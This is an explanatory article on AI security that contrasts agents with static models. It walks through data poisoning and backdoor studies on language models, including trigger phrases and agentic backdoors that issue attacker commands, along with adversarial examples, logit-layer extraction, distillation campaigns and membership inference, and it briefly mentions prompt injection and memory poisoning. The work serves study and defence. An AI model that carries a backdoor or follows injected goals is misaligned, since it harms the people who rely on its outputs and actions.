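# Security threats to AI agents compared with threats to static AI models

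## What is the difference between a model that answers and an agent that acts?

Most research on the security of artificial intelligence (AI) has focused on models that answer. A person or program supplies an input, the model returns an output, and the exchange ends. In recent years developers have put such models inside software, called AI agents, that can browse the web, run code, send messages and keep notes from one task to the next. An agent has the weaknesses of the model inside it, and others because it acts, remembers and works towards a goal. It can also do damage when nobody is attacking it.

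### Models, weights and answers

A model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, explains that when a model makes a mistake on an example during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. For the largest models, the first stage of training covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model with smaller sets of examples and feedback on its answers.

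Once training ends, the weights normally stay as they are. A user sends a query, and the model computes an output from the query and the weights. If θ stands for all the weights and x for the query, the output is

y = f_θ(x)

and the next query meets exactly the same θ. A static model is a trained model that works in this way: it maps an input to an output, with no memory between calls and no power to act. Some papers say "non-agentic" instead. A spam filter that only labels messages is a static model. So is a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-generating model behind chatbots, when it does nothing but reply. Chatbots seem to remember earlier remarks, but in the simplest design the software around the model just sends the whole conversation again with every new message.

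The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. An attacker can target the software surrounding a model as well as the model itself.

When a static model goes wrong, the immediate result is a bad output. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a review of 66 studies, that a standalone language model typically has little authority to keep state or change other systems. Many of its failures therefore stop at the generated text unless a person or another component acts on it. The consequences can be serious when another component does. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and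 Technology (NIST), mention altered images that caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes. The vision model in such a car only interprets what the camera records; the harm comes from a steering system that relies on it. A static model is fairly harmless if a careful reader checks its output before it is used, but much less so if a machine acts on that output directly.

### A bank's compliance assistant

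*Agentic AI vs Non-Agentic AI*, a University of Kent paper by Gupta, Arief and de Lemos for an April 2026 workshop, illustrates the difference with a bank that operates in several countries and must obey each one's rules.

One version of the bank's assistant only answers questions. A compliance officer learns that a regulation has changed and asks for a summary, the category of customers affected and the steps the bank must take. The assistant replies with the summary, a list of the existing "category A" customers affected (somebody has to supply the customer records), and the requirement that they re-verify their identity within 90 days. This is done through Know Your Customer (KYC) checks, which a bank uses to establish who its customers are. The assistant then stops, and the officer decides what happens next and either does it or asks another question.

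The other version is an agent that continuously monitors the rules, lists the affected customers, starts the identity checks, collects the documents, reports the results and tracks the deadline. If a step is impossible, it changes its plan without waiting for an instruction.

Suppose that both versions misread the new rule and pick category B. The first gives the officer a wrong paragraph, and she may or may not catch the mistake. The second may send thousands of customers demands for their passports before anyone at the bank has read any of them, while the category A customers approach their deadline without a warning.

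Banks still have reasons to want the second version. Gupta and colleagues cite an article about a financial company that moved its KYC process to agents, handled 3.5 times as many cases a month and cut processing time from 5–7 days to 2–4 hours, with 99.2% accuracy in document checks. These figures are second-hand and come from a single company. Even if they are correct, about eight in every thousand checks would be wrong, and an agent may act on an error before anyone notices it.

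### The agent loop

Vassilev and colleagues define an agent as a software system that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the model's outputs (for instance by calling a function the model has selected) and includes the results in the model's next prompt. An agent does not require a new kind of model, and the bank's agent may contain the same LLM that answers the officer's questions. The difference is the program around the LLM, which developers call scaffolding.

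For the bank, one turn of the loop could go like this:

1. The program assembles what the model needs to see: the goal, a description of the available tools and the latest observation, say a regulator's web page with a new rule on it.
2. The model reasons over this material and produces text that names a next step, such as a search of the customer database for category A.
3. The program recognises the text as a request for a tool and runs the tool with the inputs that the model supplied. A tool is any function that the program can call, from a database search to an email account or a payment service.
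4. The program stores the result. Some of it goes into the running record of the current task, and some may go into a long-term memory that later tasks can read.
5. The program puts the result into the next prompt and the loop starts again, until the task is finished or the program reaches a limit on time or cost.

The model only writes a request, which the program carries out on the database with whatever permissions the bank has granted. These permissions vary by tool. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) distinguishes tools that can only read data from those that can write it, and tools that reach a single user's files from those that reach the whole system. It also treats the loop as a series of discrete turns, in which each action finishes and returns an observation before the next one begins.

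A static model's input comes from outside, whereas part of an agent's input at turn t+1 comes from its own output at turn t, through whatever the tool did in between. A mistake in one turn can therefore become evidence in the next, even though the model's weights have not changed.

Other definitions emphasize different features. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that an agent can plan, adapt over many steps and interact with its environment "with little to no human oversight". *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks, stresses that an agentic system causes side effects beyond the model. An assistant that asks the compliance officer to approve every email is an agent under NIST's definition but arguably not under the Singapore one. For security, NIST's definition is more practical than the Singapore one because an engineer can check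 the code for the loop, whereas the amount of oversight may change whenever a customer alters a setting.

### Describing an attacker

Security researchers describe an attack with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, what he can reach and what he knows. (The word "model" has its everyday sense here and does not refer to an AI model.)

An attacker wants to violate some property of the system. Integrity means that the system does its intended job correctly, and an attacker violates it by making the bank's assistant leave a group of customers off the list. Availability means that legitimate users have timely and reliable access, and an attacker violates it by tying up the assistant until the 90 days have run out. Confidentiality means that restricted information, such as passport scans or the model's own weights, stays restricted. As Vassilev and colleagues explain, machine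 learning papers tend to say "privacy" where other security researchers say "confidentiality", and they use the word for secrets about the model as well as for personal data. For models that generate text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add a further aim, misuse, in which an attacker gets round the owner's restrictions on what the model may produce.

An attacker's access depends partly on timing. During training, an attacker may be able to insert or change some of the examples, or tamper with the weights or source code. After training, the attacker may have only query access, which allows sending inputs and seeing outputs as any customer would. If the system consults outside material, an attacker can also edit a web page or document that the system will later read, without communicating with the system directly. The NIST taxonomy calls this resource control.

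Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and architecture. Researchers study this case mainly to learn how a system withstands the worst possible adversary. In a black-box attack, the most practical kind, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the ordinary interface reveals. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, perhaps of the architecture but not the weights.

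An attacker has more to learn about an agent than about a model that only answers. According to *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, the attacker may know the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), especially if the software is open source. The attacker may also know which tools are available and may infer the current task by watching what the agent does, but usually cannot read other users' private data in the agent's memory.

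An agent also has more security properties that an attacker can violate. Baek and colleagues keep the three classic properties and add several for agents, including the integrity of the goal, of stored state and knowledge, and of actions and authorisations. Goal integrity is the least familiar of these. An agent can reason without error and still lack goal integrity if it is pursuing an attacker's objective.

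Experimenters usually report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated aim. Thirty successes in 200 attempts make a rate of 15%. The figure means little without the aim. "The model produced a forbidden sentence" and "the agent sent the file to an outsider" are different achievements, and Baek and colleagues found the measures in their selected studies too varied for easy comparison. The number of chances matters too. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

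1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 2% and n at 100, the formula gives about 87%. This is a rough guide, because real attempts on the same system are seldom independent. Still, a 2% success rate should worry a bank whose agent reads hundreds of documents a day more than a bank whose officer asks one question a week.

### Threats from data, models and behaviour

Gupta and colleagues write that security research on non-agentic AI has traditionally dealt with data-centric and model-centric threats. Data-centric threats corrupt or expose the training data. Examples include the leakage of private records and data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts or changes training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Model-centric threats target the trained model. An attacker might copy it through its answers to queries (model extraction), alter its weights, or craft inputs that cause it to make errors.

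They say agents introduce behaviour-centric threats, which arise from "the system's ability to act, remember, and pursue goals over time". They give four examples. Prompt injection plants instructions that redirect the agent's goals. Memory poisoning adds false or malicious entries to the agent's stored memory, which affect what it does later. An agent with tools can take unauthorised or unsafe actions. When several agents work together, one agent's failure can spread to the others.

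The Kent paper is a literature review that draws on 40 of the 60 relevant papers found. It includes no experiments, so its distinction is a way of sorting threats, and measurements have to come from elsewhere. Practitioners seem to share the intuition behind the distinction. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to a NIST consultation widely agreed that agents present novel security threats, though they also thought that established security principles remain relevant with some adaptation. The Kent paper compares the risks of the two kinds of system side by side in a table. Other researchers draw the boundary less sharply. For example, *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) has a separate class for threats that a model already faces and an agent amplifies.

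### Agency by degrees

Real systems do not divide neatly into those that answer and those that act. Gupta and colleagues offer a rubric that grades a system on six dimensions at three levels, from basic to fully autonomous. Three of the six bear most directly on security:

| Dimension | Basic | Moderately autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Needs constant human intervention | Works alone for most of the task, asks for help when blocked | Independent, with human oversight only for critical final approvals |
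| Tool use | None | Calls tools to fetch data or do basic tasks such as search and email | Selects and chains several tools without guidance |
| Memory | None; every turn is new | Short-term | Long-term, across sessions |

The remaining dimensions are goal orientation, reasoning and planning, and safety guardrails. Booking a flight illustrates the scale. A system low on the scale finds flights and leaves the traveller to enter the details and pay. A system high on the scale checks the calendar, chooses a flight, books it, pays with a virtual card and adds the confirmation to the calendar. If the flight has sold out, it finds another.

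The rubric gives no scores or thresholds, and it is easy to put a system in the wrong column. In the slides for the April 2026 talk, the bank's "agentic" assistant waits for the officer's prompt, as the other assistant does, and then returns a fuller answer that explains how customers can upload their documents or bring them to the bank. By NIST's definition, that assistant is still a model that answers. The paper's example shows the difference because the assistant starts the checks itself.

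A system can rank high on one row and low on another, which changes the threats it is exposed to. If the answering version of the bank's assistant has an email account but no memory, it can write to the wrong customers, but it cannot carry a planted falsehood from Monday's task into Tuesday's. With a memory and no email account, it can keep the falsehood for months but cannot send anything.

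## How can an attacker make a static model wrong?

A static model computes each answer from the query and its weights, so an attacker must change one of them to make the answer wrong. Data poisoning changes the weights by altering the examples the model learns from. An adversarial example is a query changed slightly so that the model answers it wrongly. Vassilev and colleagues date adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004, and the first known poisoning attack, on software that learned to recognise computer worms, to 2006.

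### Poisoning as a two-level problem

In a poisoning attack, the attacker picks some training examples, the developer trains a model on them together with everything else, and the result decides whether the attack has worked. Call the clean training data D and the poisoned examples P. The developer looks for the weights that give the lowest loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on the training data:

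θ*(P) = the θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P)

The attacker looks for the examples that will serve his aim best once the developer has finished:

maximise A(θ*(P)) over every P with at most n examples

A measures how well the finished model serves the attacker, for instance by how often it classifies a particular fraudster as honest. This is a bilevel problem, because one optimisation sits inside the other.

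To compare two sets of poisoned training data exactly, an attacker would have to train the model once on each. This is feasible for a small statistical model but impractical for a large language model, so attackers take shortcuts. They can tune the poisoned data on a substitute model and hope it also works on the real one. They can also skip the optimisation and insert examples with wrong labels, such as fraudulent payments marked as legitimate, a method called label flipping.

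Sometimes the attacker cannot choose the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malware, but the service's antivirus tools label it. Attacks that work under this restriction are called clean-label attacks, and they usually need more poisoned examples.

### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning

The attacker's aim can be broad or narrow. Indiscriminate poisoning makes the model worse at everything, until its owner can no longer use it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack on a spam filter in which the attackers sent spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages. The owner of such a filter usually notices, because the filter's accuracy falls on any ordinary test.

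For language models, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how this kind of damage grows. They trained models on text with different shares of poison and tested them on clean text. Their measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next piece of text. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed

Δ ≈ C · r^a

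where r is the poisoned share of the training data, and C and a are constants fitted to the measurements. Halder and colleagues prove that a would generally equal 2 if the weights responded smoothly to the poison. A well-trained model sits at the bottom of a valley in the loss, and a small step away from the bottom raises the loss only by the square of the step. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with the size of the model and the length of training. The explanation that Halder and colleagues offer, which relies on rare and extreme examples in the data, is still a hypothesis for real language models. In any case the damage depends on the share of poison, so more clean data dilutes it.

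Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on chosen inputs and leaves its other answers unchanged. The target may be a single photograph or a whole group, such as all customers from one region. Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the attack unless they include the target.

Backdoor poisoning plants a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first such attack, from 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The trained classifier assigned any image with the patch to that class and handled other images normally. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input, because somebody has to supply the trigger. The attacker doesn't need to control the later input if the trigger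 is something that users type anyway.

An attacker who can change a model's weights directly does not need to tamper with its training data. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model by sending weight updates to a central server, and a dishonest participant can send harmful updates. A supplier can also tamper with a finished model before a customer downloads it. Some attacks hide a backdoor in the network's architecture. A bank that downloads a ready-made model therefore trusts everyone who has handled the file.

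### How many poisoned documents are enough?

Large language models learn from text that developers collect from the public web, and in 2023 Carlini and colleagues argued that outsiders could tamper with such collections cheaply. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and users download the content themselves. If an address has expired, an attacker can buy it and post different content there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review of threats, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large image dataset, this way at about $60. Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

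Most later experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1%. This made large models look safer than small ones, because they train on more data and the attacker would have to supply more text to reach 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute.

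The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (essentially the weights). Half of the models, including all those of the two largest sizes, were trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest were trained on about 260 billion tokens. The other half were trained on either half or twice as much text per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. Digital Watch's *Study warns that LLMs are vulnerable to minimal tampering* gives the trigger as "sudo", a word familiar to programmers. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

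The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents in the training text but worked with 250 at every model size. Souly and colleagues counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a success, and the rise exceeded 200 at the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. A share of 0.1% would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished chatbot (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution of the poisoned examples by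 clean data.

The figure of 250 may not hold for other attacks. Anthropic itself describes the backdoors as simple ones that trigger low-stakes behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models, and that producing gibberish is very different from learning to steal data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, but they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

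In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a harder behaviour, in which the finished model issues an attacker's command to a computer. They poisoned only pretraining, the first stage of training, and kept post-training clean. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed in all five runs, on models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. With 2,500, it worked on 1.4% of prompts in one run of the largest model, counting any prompt that succeeded at least once in 32 attempts. With roughly half a million, or 0.1% of the text, the rate for that model was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters and 92.7% when it was an ordinary file path.

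These results do not show whether the number of documents or their share matters more for complex behaviours. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the attack worked on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of prompts, in order of increasing model size. Each figure comes from a single run. Elsewhere in the study, runs that differed only in their random starting point ranged from 3.8% to 20%, so much of the variation could be chance.

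In fine-tuning, clean data can help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) measured how often models replied in German after training on poisoned examples. A model trained only on 5,000 poisoned examples never replied in German, however long the training lasted. Adding clean data made the attack work, but when there were few poisoned examples, too much clean data weakened it again. Neither the number of poisoned examples alone nor their share of the training data alone can explain these results.

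An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments posted under web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of the comments survived the conversion of a page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages survived the filters that developers use to remove poor text. Multiplied together, these give

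0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. An attacker who wants 250 documents in the collection would need to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues put the range at 100,000 to a million, which they consider within reach of automated commenting. They did not post anything on real websites, whose protection against bots might lower the odds.

They also found that gibberish makes poor poison. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it, and the rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of false claims written in natural language. However, post-training can weaken the effect of false claims. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained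 after post-training. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. The two teams planted different behaviours, which may explain the disagreement. Neither tested models with more than 4 billion parameters, so their results provide little evidence about the largest commercial models.

### Adversarial examples

To create an adversarial example, the attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for a small change δ to the input x that makes the model as wrong as possible:

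maximise L(f_θ(x + δ), t), with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every feature i

Here t is the correct answer, a feature is one number in the input (such as the brightness of a pixel), and ε is the largest change allowed to any feature. The developer adjusts θ during training to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss.

A simple linear model shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose that a filter multiplies each of 1,000 features by a weight, adds up the results and blocks a message if the total is above zero. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a certain message scores 0.6. The attacker changes each feature by 0.1, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. Each change lowers the score by 0.001, and together they lower it by

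1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0

The message now scores −0.4 and gets through. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.03. The attack works because all the small changes push the score in the same direction. It becomes stronger as the number of features grows, and an image can easily have a hundred thousand.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2015 that neural networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly over short distances. Their fast gradient sign method computes how the loss responds to each input feature and shifts each one by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Ilyas and colleagues explained adversarial examples differently in 2019, arguing that models rely on patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but that people do not notice. On that account, an adversarial example disturbs these useful patterns,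 which helps to explain why defences often reduce accuracy.

An attacker does not need to see a model's weights to make it wrong. The attacker can build a substitute model and create adversarial examples for it, since these often work on other models too. The attacker can also send the real model slightly different inputs and observe its answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attacks can also involve changes to physical objects. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers.

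Text is harder to alter in this way because an attacker can't add 0.1 to a word. The attacker has to replace words or characters, and the change must preserve the meaning instead of staying under a size limit. In one attack on chatbots, researchers drew a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. The chatbots refused requests that used the plain word but answered when the picture replaced it.

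Outside the laboratory, attackers often use cruder methods. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent sites had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. A determined attacker could use optimisation, but a defender who prepares only for optimised attacks may miss the common ones.

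### Entry, timing, reach and repair

Suppose the bank's static assistant uses a language model that a supplier trains on web text. A money launderer who hides funds in family foundations wants the bank to stop checking them. He publishes thousands of pages and comments falsely claiming that a new rule exempts such foundations from identity checks. Months later, the supplier collects the text and trains its model on it. When the bank's compliance officer later asks whether a foundation must re-verify its identity, the assistant says no.

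The officer supplied the trigger by mentioning foundations. Her questions about other customers still get correct answers, so she has no particular reason to be suspicious. Nobody has demonstrated this attack on a bank, and Graf and colleagues' results suggest that post-training could remove much of the false belief. However, Hu and colleagues found that poison worked much better when it stated a rule in ordinary prose than when it imitated a conversation. With the file-path trigger, the rates for their largest model were 92.7% for prose and 3.2% for imitated conversation.

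An attacker who launders bad data into the training set finishes before training begins, and the wrong output appears only when someone asks a question that triggers it. An attacker who uses an adversarial example acts after training and gets the wrong output immediately. In both cases, the output does harm only if someone relies on it.

The damage can still spread widely because the same weights process every user's query. If the supplier sells the model to fifty banks, all fifty receive the false exemption. An adversarial example changes only one query, but it exploits a weakness in the shared weights, so anyone who learns the trick can use it on any copy of the model.

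The same fact makes repair difficult. The supplier can delete the launderer's pages, but that does not change the trained weights. The weights contain no separate entry for the false rule that an engineer could delete, as she could delete a false note from an agent's memory. Vassilev and colleagues list pruning (removing parts of the network), fine-tuning and retraining as possible repairs for a detected backdoor. Further training does not always help. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the file-path backdoor stood at 92.0% after the first stage of clean post-training and 92.7% after the last. Graf and colleagues warn that a developer may have to retrain from scratch, and the new model will be no better unless the developer finds the poison first. With adversarial examples, there may be no bad data to remove. The usual remedy is to train the model on altered inputs with their correct answers,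 which also changes the weights.

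## How can an attacker copy a model or expose its data?

An attacker can also learn secrets from a static model's answers without making those answers wrong. He may copy the model itself or expose records in its training data, and both kinds of attack violate confidentiality. The attacker usually has only query access, so he has to get this information from the answers.

### Solving for the weights

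Model extraction, or copying a model through its answers, is easiest when the model is simple. Suppose that a bank scores the risk of each payment with a linear model of two features, the amount in thousands of euros (x₁) and the age of the account in years (x₂):

f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The attacker knows the form of the model but not the numbers w₁, w₂ and b. If the bank's software returns the exact score for any payment, three queries are enough:

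f(0, 0) = b = 2.0

f(1, 0) = w₁ + b = 2.5

f(0, 1) = w₂ + b = 1.7

Subtraction gives w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.3, so the attacker now has an exact copy of the model. If the bank blocks every payment that scores above 3, he can calculate without further queries that 4,000 euros from a two-year-old account would score 3.4 and be blocked, while the same amount from a four-year-old account would score 2.8 and go through. A linear model with n features has n + 1 unknown numbers, so copying it takes n + 1 suitable queries.

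Tramèr and colleagues introduced this equation-solving attack in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) and tested it on the online services of BigML and Amazon. (An API, or application programming interface, lets other programs query a service.) Many such services return a probability p instead of a raw score z. When p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the attacker can recover z by computing ln(p/(1 − p)) and then solve linear equations as before. A service that returns only a label, such as "block", reveals much less per query. The attacker can still train a substitute model on the labels, but Tramèr and colleagues found this less effective.

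Equation solving recovers the weights exactly, but the attacker has to know the model's architecture first, as the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) points out. The method also becomes impractical as models grow. A large language model has billions of weights in many nonlinear layers, and nobody has found a way to solve for all of them.

### The final layer of a production model

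The last layer of a language model is a partial exception because it is linear. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this linearity to recover the layer from commercial models that they could only query (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

The earlier layers turn a prompt into a list of h numbers, g. The last layer multiplies g by a matrix W and produces one score, called a logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary:

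z = W · g

A final step converts the logits into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than the model's hidden dimension, h. The smallest LLaMA model, for instance, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an h of 4,096, so its 32,000 logits cannot vary independently.

In a toy model with three tokens and h = 1, the matrix W is a single column of three numbers, and every answer's logits are a multiple of that column. If one prompt gives the logits (2, 4, 6), another may give (1, 2, 3) or (−3, −6, −9), but never (1, 5, 2). After two answers, the attacker can see that h is 1 and knows the column except for its scale. For a real model, the attacker collects the logits for more than h random prompts and finds h by counting how many of these logit vectors are linearly independent. The same calculation gives W · G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix that corresponds to the unknown scale in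 the toy model.

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits, but some returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. The researchers used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fixed reference token, and worked out the original logits from the differences between each token's log-probability and the reference token's. They repeated this across the vocabulary to reconstruct the full list of logits.

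They attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission. For two older models, ada and babbage, they recovered the whole matrix (apart from G) for less than $20 in total. After alignment with the real matrix, the typical error was below 0.001. The attack on ada took fewer than 20 million queries. They also found the exact h of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800, and estimated that recovering the full matrices would cost about $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI asked them not to publish those values of h. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness and estimated that h is about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

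OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. Carlini and colleagues do not describe the changes, but they propose, among other defenses, refusing queries that ask for both a bias and log-probabilities, which would make the attack cost ten times as much. In 2023, OpenAI had already removed another combination of options that would have made the attack cheaper.

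In the smallest LLaMA model, the stolen layer would hold about 131 million (32,000 × 4,096) of some seven billion weights, or roughly 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers behind it and no immediate practical use for what they had taken. They left open whether such attacks are more dangerous than training a new model on the original's answers.

### Distillation

Training a new model on another model's answers is called distillation. The attacker sends many queries x₁, x₂, … and records the answers y₁, y₂, …. He then trains his own model, with weights φ, to give the same answers:

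φ* = the φ that minimises the sum of L(f_φ(x_i), y_i) over all i

An attacker who distils a model never learns its weights, θ, and does not need to know its architecture. Carlini and colleagues distinguish two aims in model stealing: fidelity, where the copy behaves like the original on every input, and accuracy, where it does a particular job as well as the original. Solving for the weights gives fidelity. Distillation aims at accuracy, which is enough for a company that wants to sell a good programming assistant. Developers also commonly distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but they object when somebody else does it without permission.

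The largest reported cases come from the alleged victims' own accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. It does not sell access to Claude in China, and says the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The main targets were Claude's abilities in reasoning, programming and tool use. In the exchanges attributed to DeepSeek, Claude was asked to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which is useful material for training a model to reason. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax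 moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and reports from industry partners. It has not published the records outsiders would need to check this claim.

Later claims are much larger. In June 2026, Anthropic accused operators linked to the technology company Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of, according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. By September it was accusing seven Chinese laboratories. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a report by *The Hacker News*, gives 151 million exchanges for one Alibaba operation, about nine times the February total. It also describes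 new methods in which some companies allegedly passed their own customers' requests to Claude without telling them, and some allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers. Such purchases are harder to stop than direct queries, as Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, because the people who typed the questions may have been ordinary customers.

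Other American organisations have made similar accusations. In a letter of February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek was distilling its models (Computer Weekly, *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*). In April, the US government accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 8 September, US agencies named six Chinese companies.

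The accusers have their own interests. Anthropic competes with these companies. It already supported restrictions on chip exports to China, and it uses the campaigns to argue for them. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that distillation is a standard way to compress models and that the accusations are meant to hold China back. According to Computer Weekly, many people accuse the American developers themselves of training on other people's data without permission.

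Even if every figure is right, the number of exchanges measures only how much the companies took, not how much it helped them. Anthropic claims that the Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. However, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector. To measure the benefit, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare the two.

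### Was this record in the training data?

A model's weights can also reveal information about its training data. In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in that data. The answer can be sensitive even if the attacker already has the record. Suppose a bank trains a model only on the records of customers it has investigated for money laundering. Anyone who learns that a customer's record was in the training data also learns that the bank investigated her.

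A model usually has a lower loss on examples it saw in training, so the simplest attack flags every record with a low loss as training data. This works badly because a standard legal disclaimer is easy to predict even if the model has never seen it, and an oddly worded letter is hard to predict even if it has. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) reports that attacks improve greatly when the attacker sets a separate loss threshold for each record.

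Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, proposed a method that does this, the likelihood ratio attack. The attacker trains many reference models on data like the target's, some with the record x and some without it. He measures the loss of each reference model on x and fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that saw x and another to the losses of those that did not. Then he measures the target model's loss on x, written ℓ, and compares how likely that loss is under each curve:

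Λ(x) = p_in(ℓ) / p_out(ℓ)

Suppose the losses average 2.0 with the record and 2.6 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the target's loss is 2.1, the ratio is about 20, meaning this loss is about 20 times as likely if the record was in the data as if it wasn't. If the loss is 2.3, halfway between the averages, the ratio is 1 and the attacker learns nothing about whether the record was in the data.

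The attacker concludes that a record was in the training data when the ratio exceeds a threshold. If the curves are accurate, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other test based on the same loss finds more training records at the same false-positive rate. Bell curves are only an approximation, so the attack can do worse in practice.

Researchers judge such an attack by its true-positive rate (the share of members it catches) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly accuses). Take 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are in the training data, and two attacks:

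| | Members caught | Non-members accused | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A (60% true positives, 30% false positives) | 600 | 29,700 | 2% |
| Attack B (10% true positives, 0.1% false positives) | 100 | 99 | 50% |

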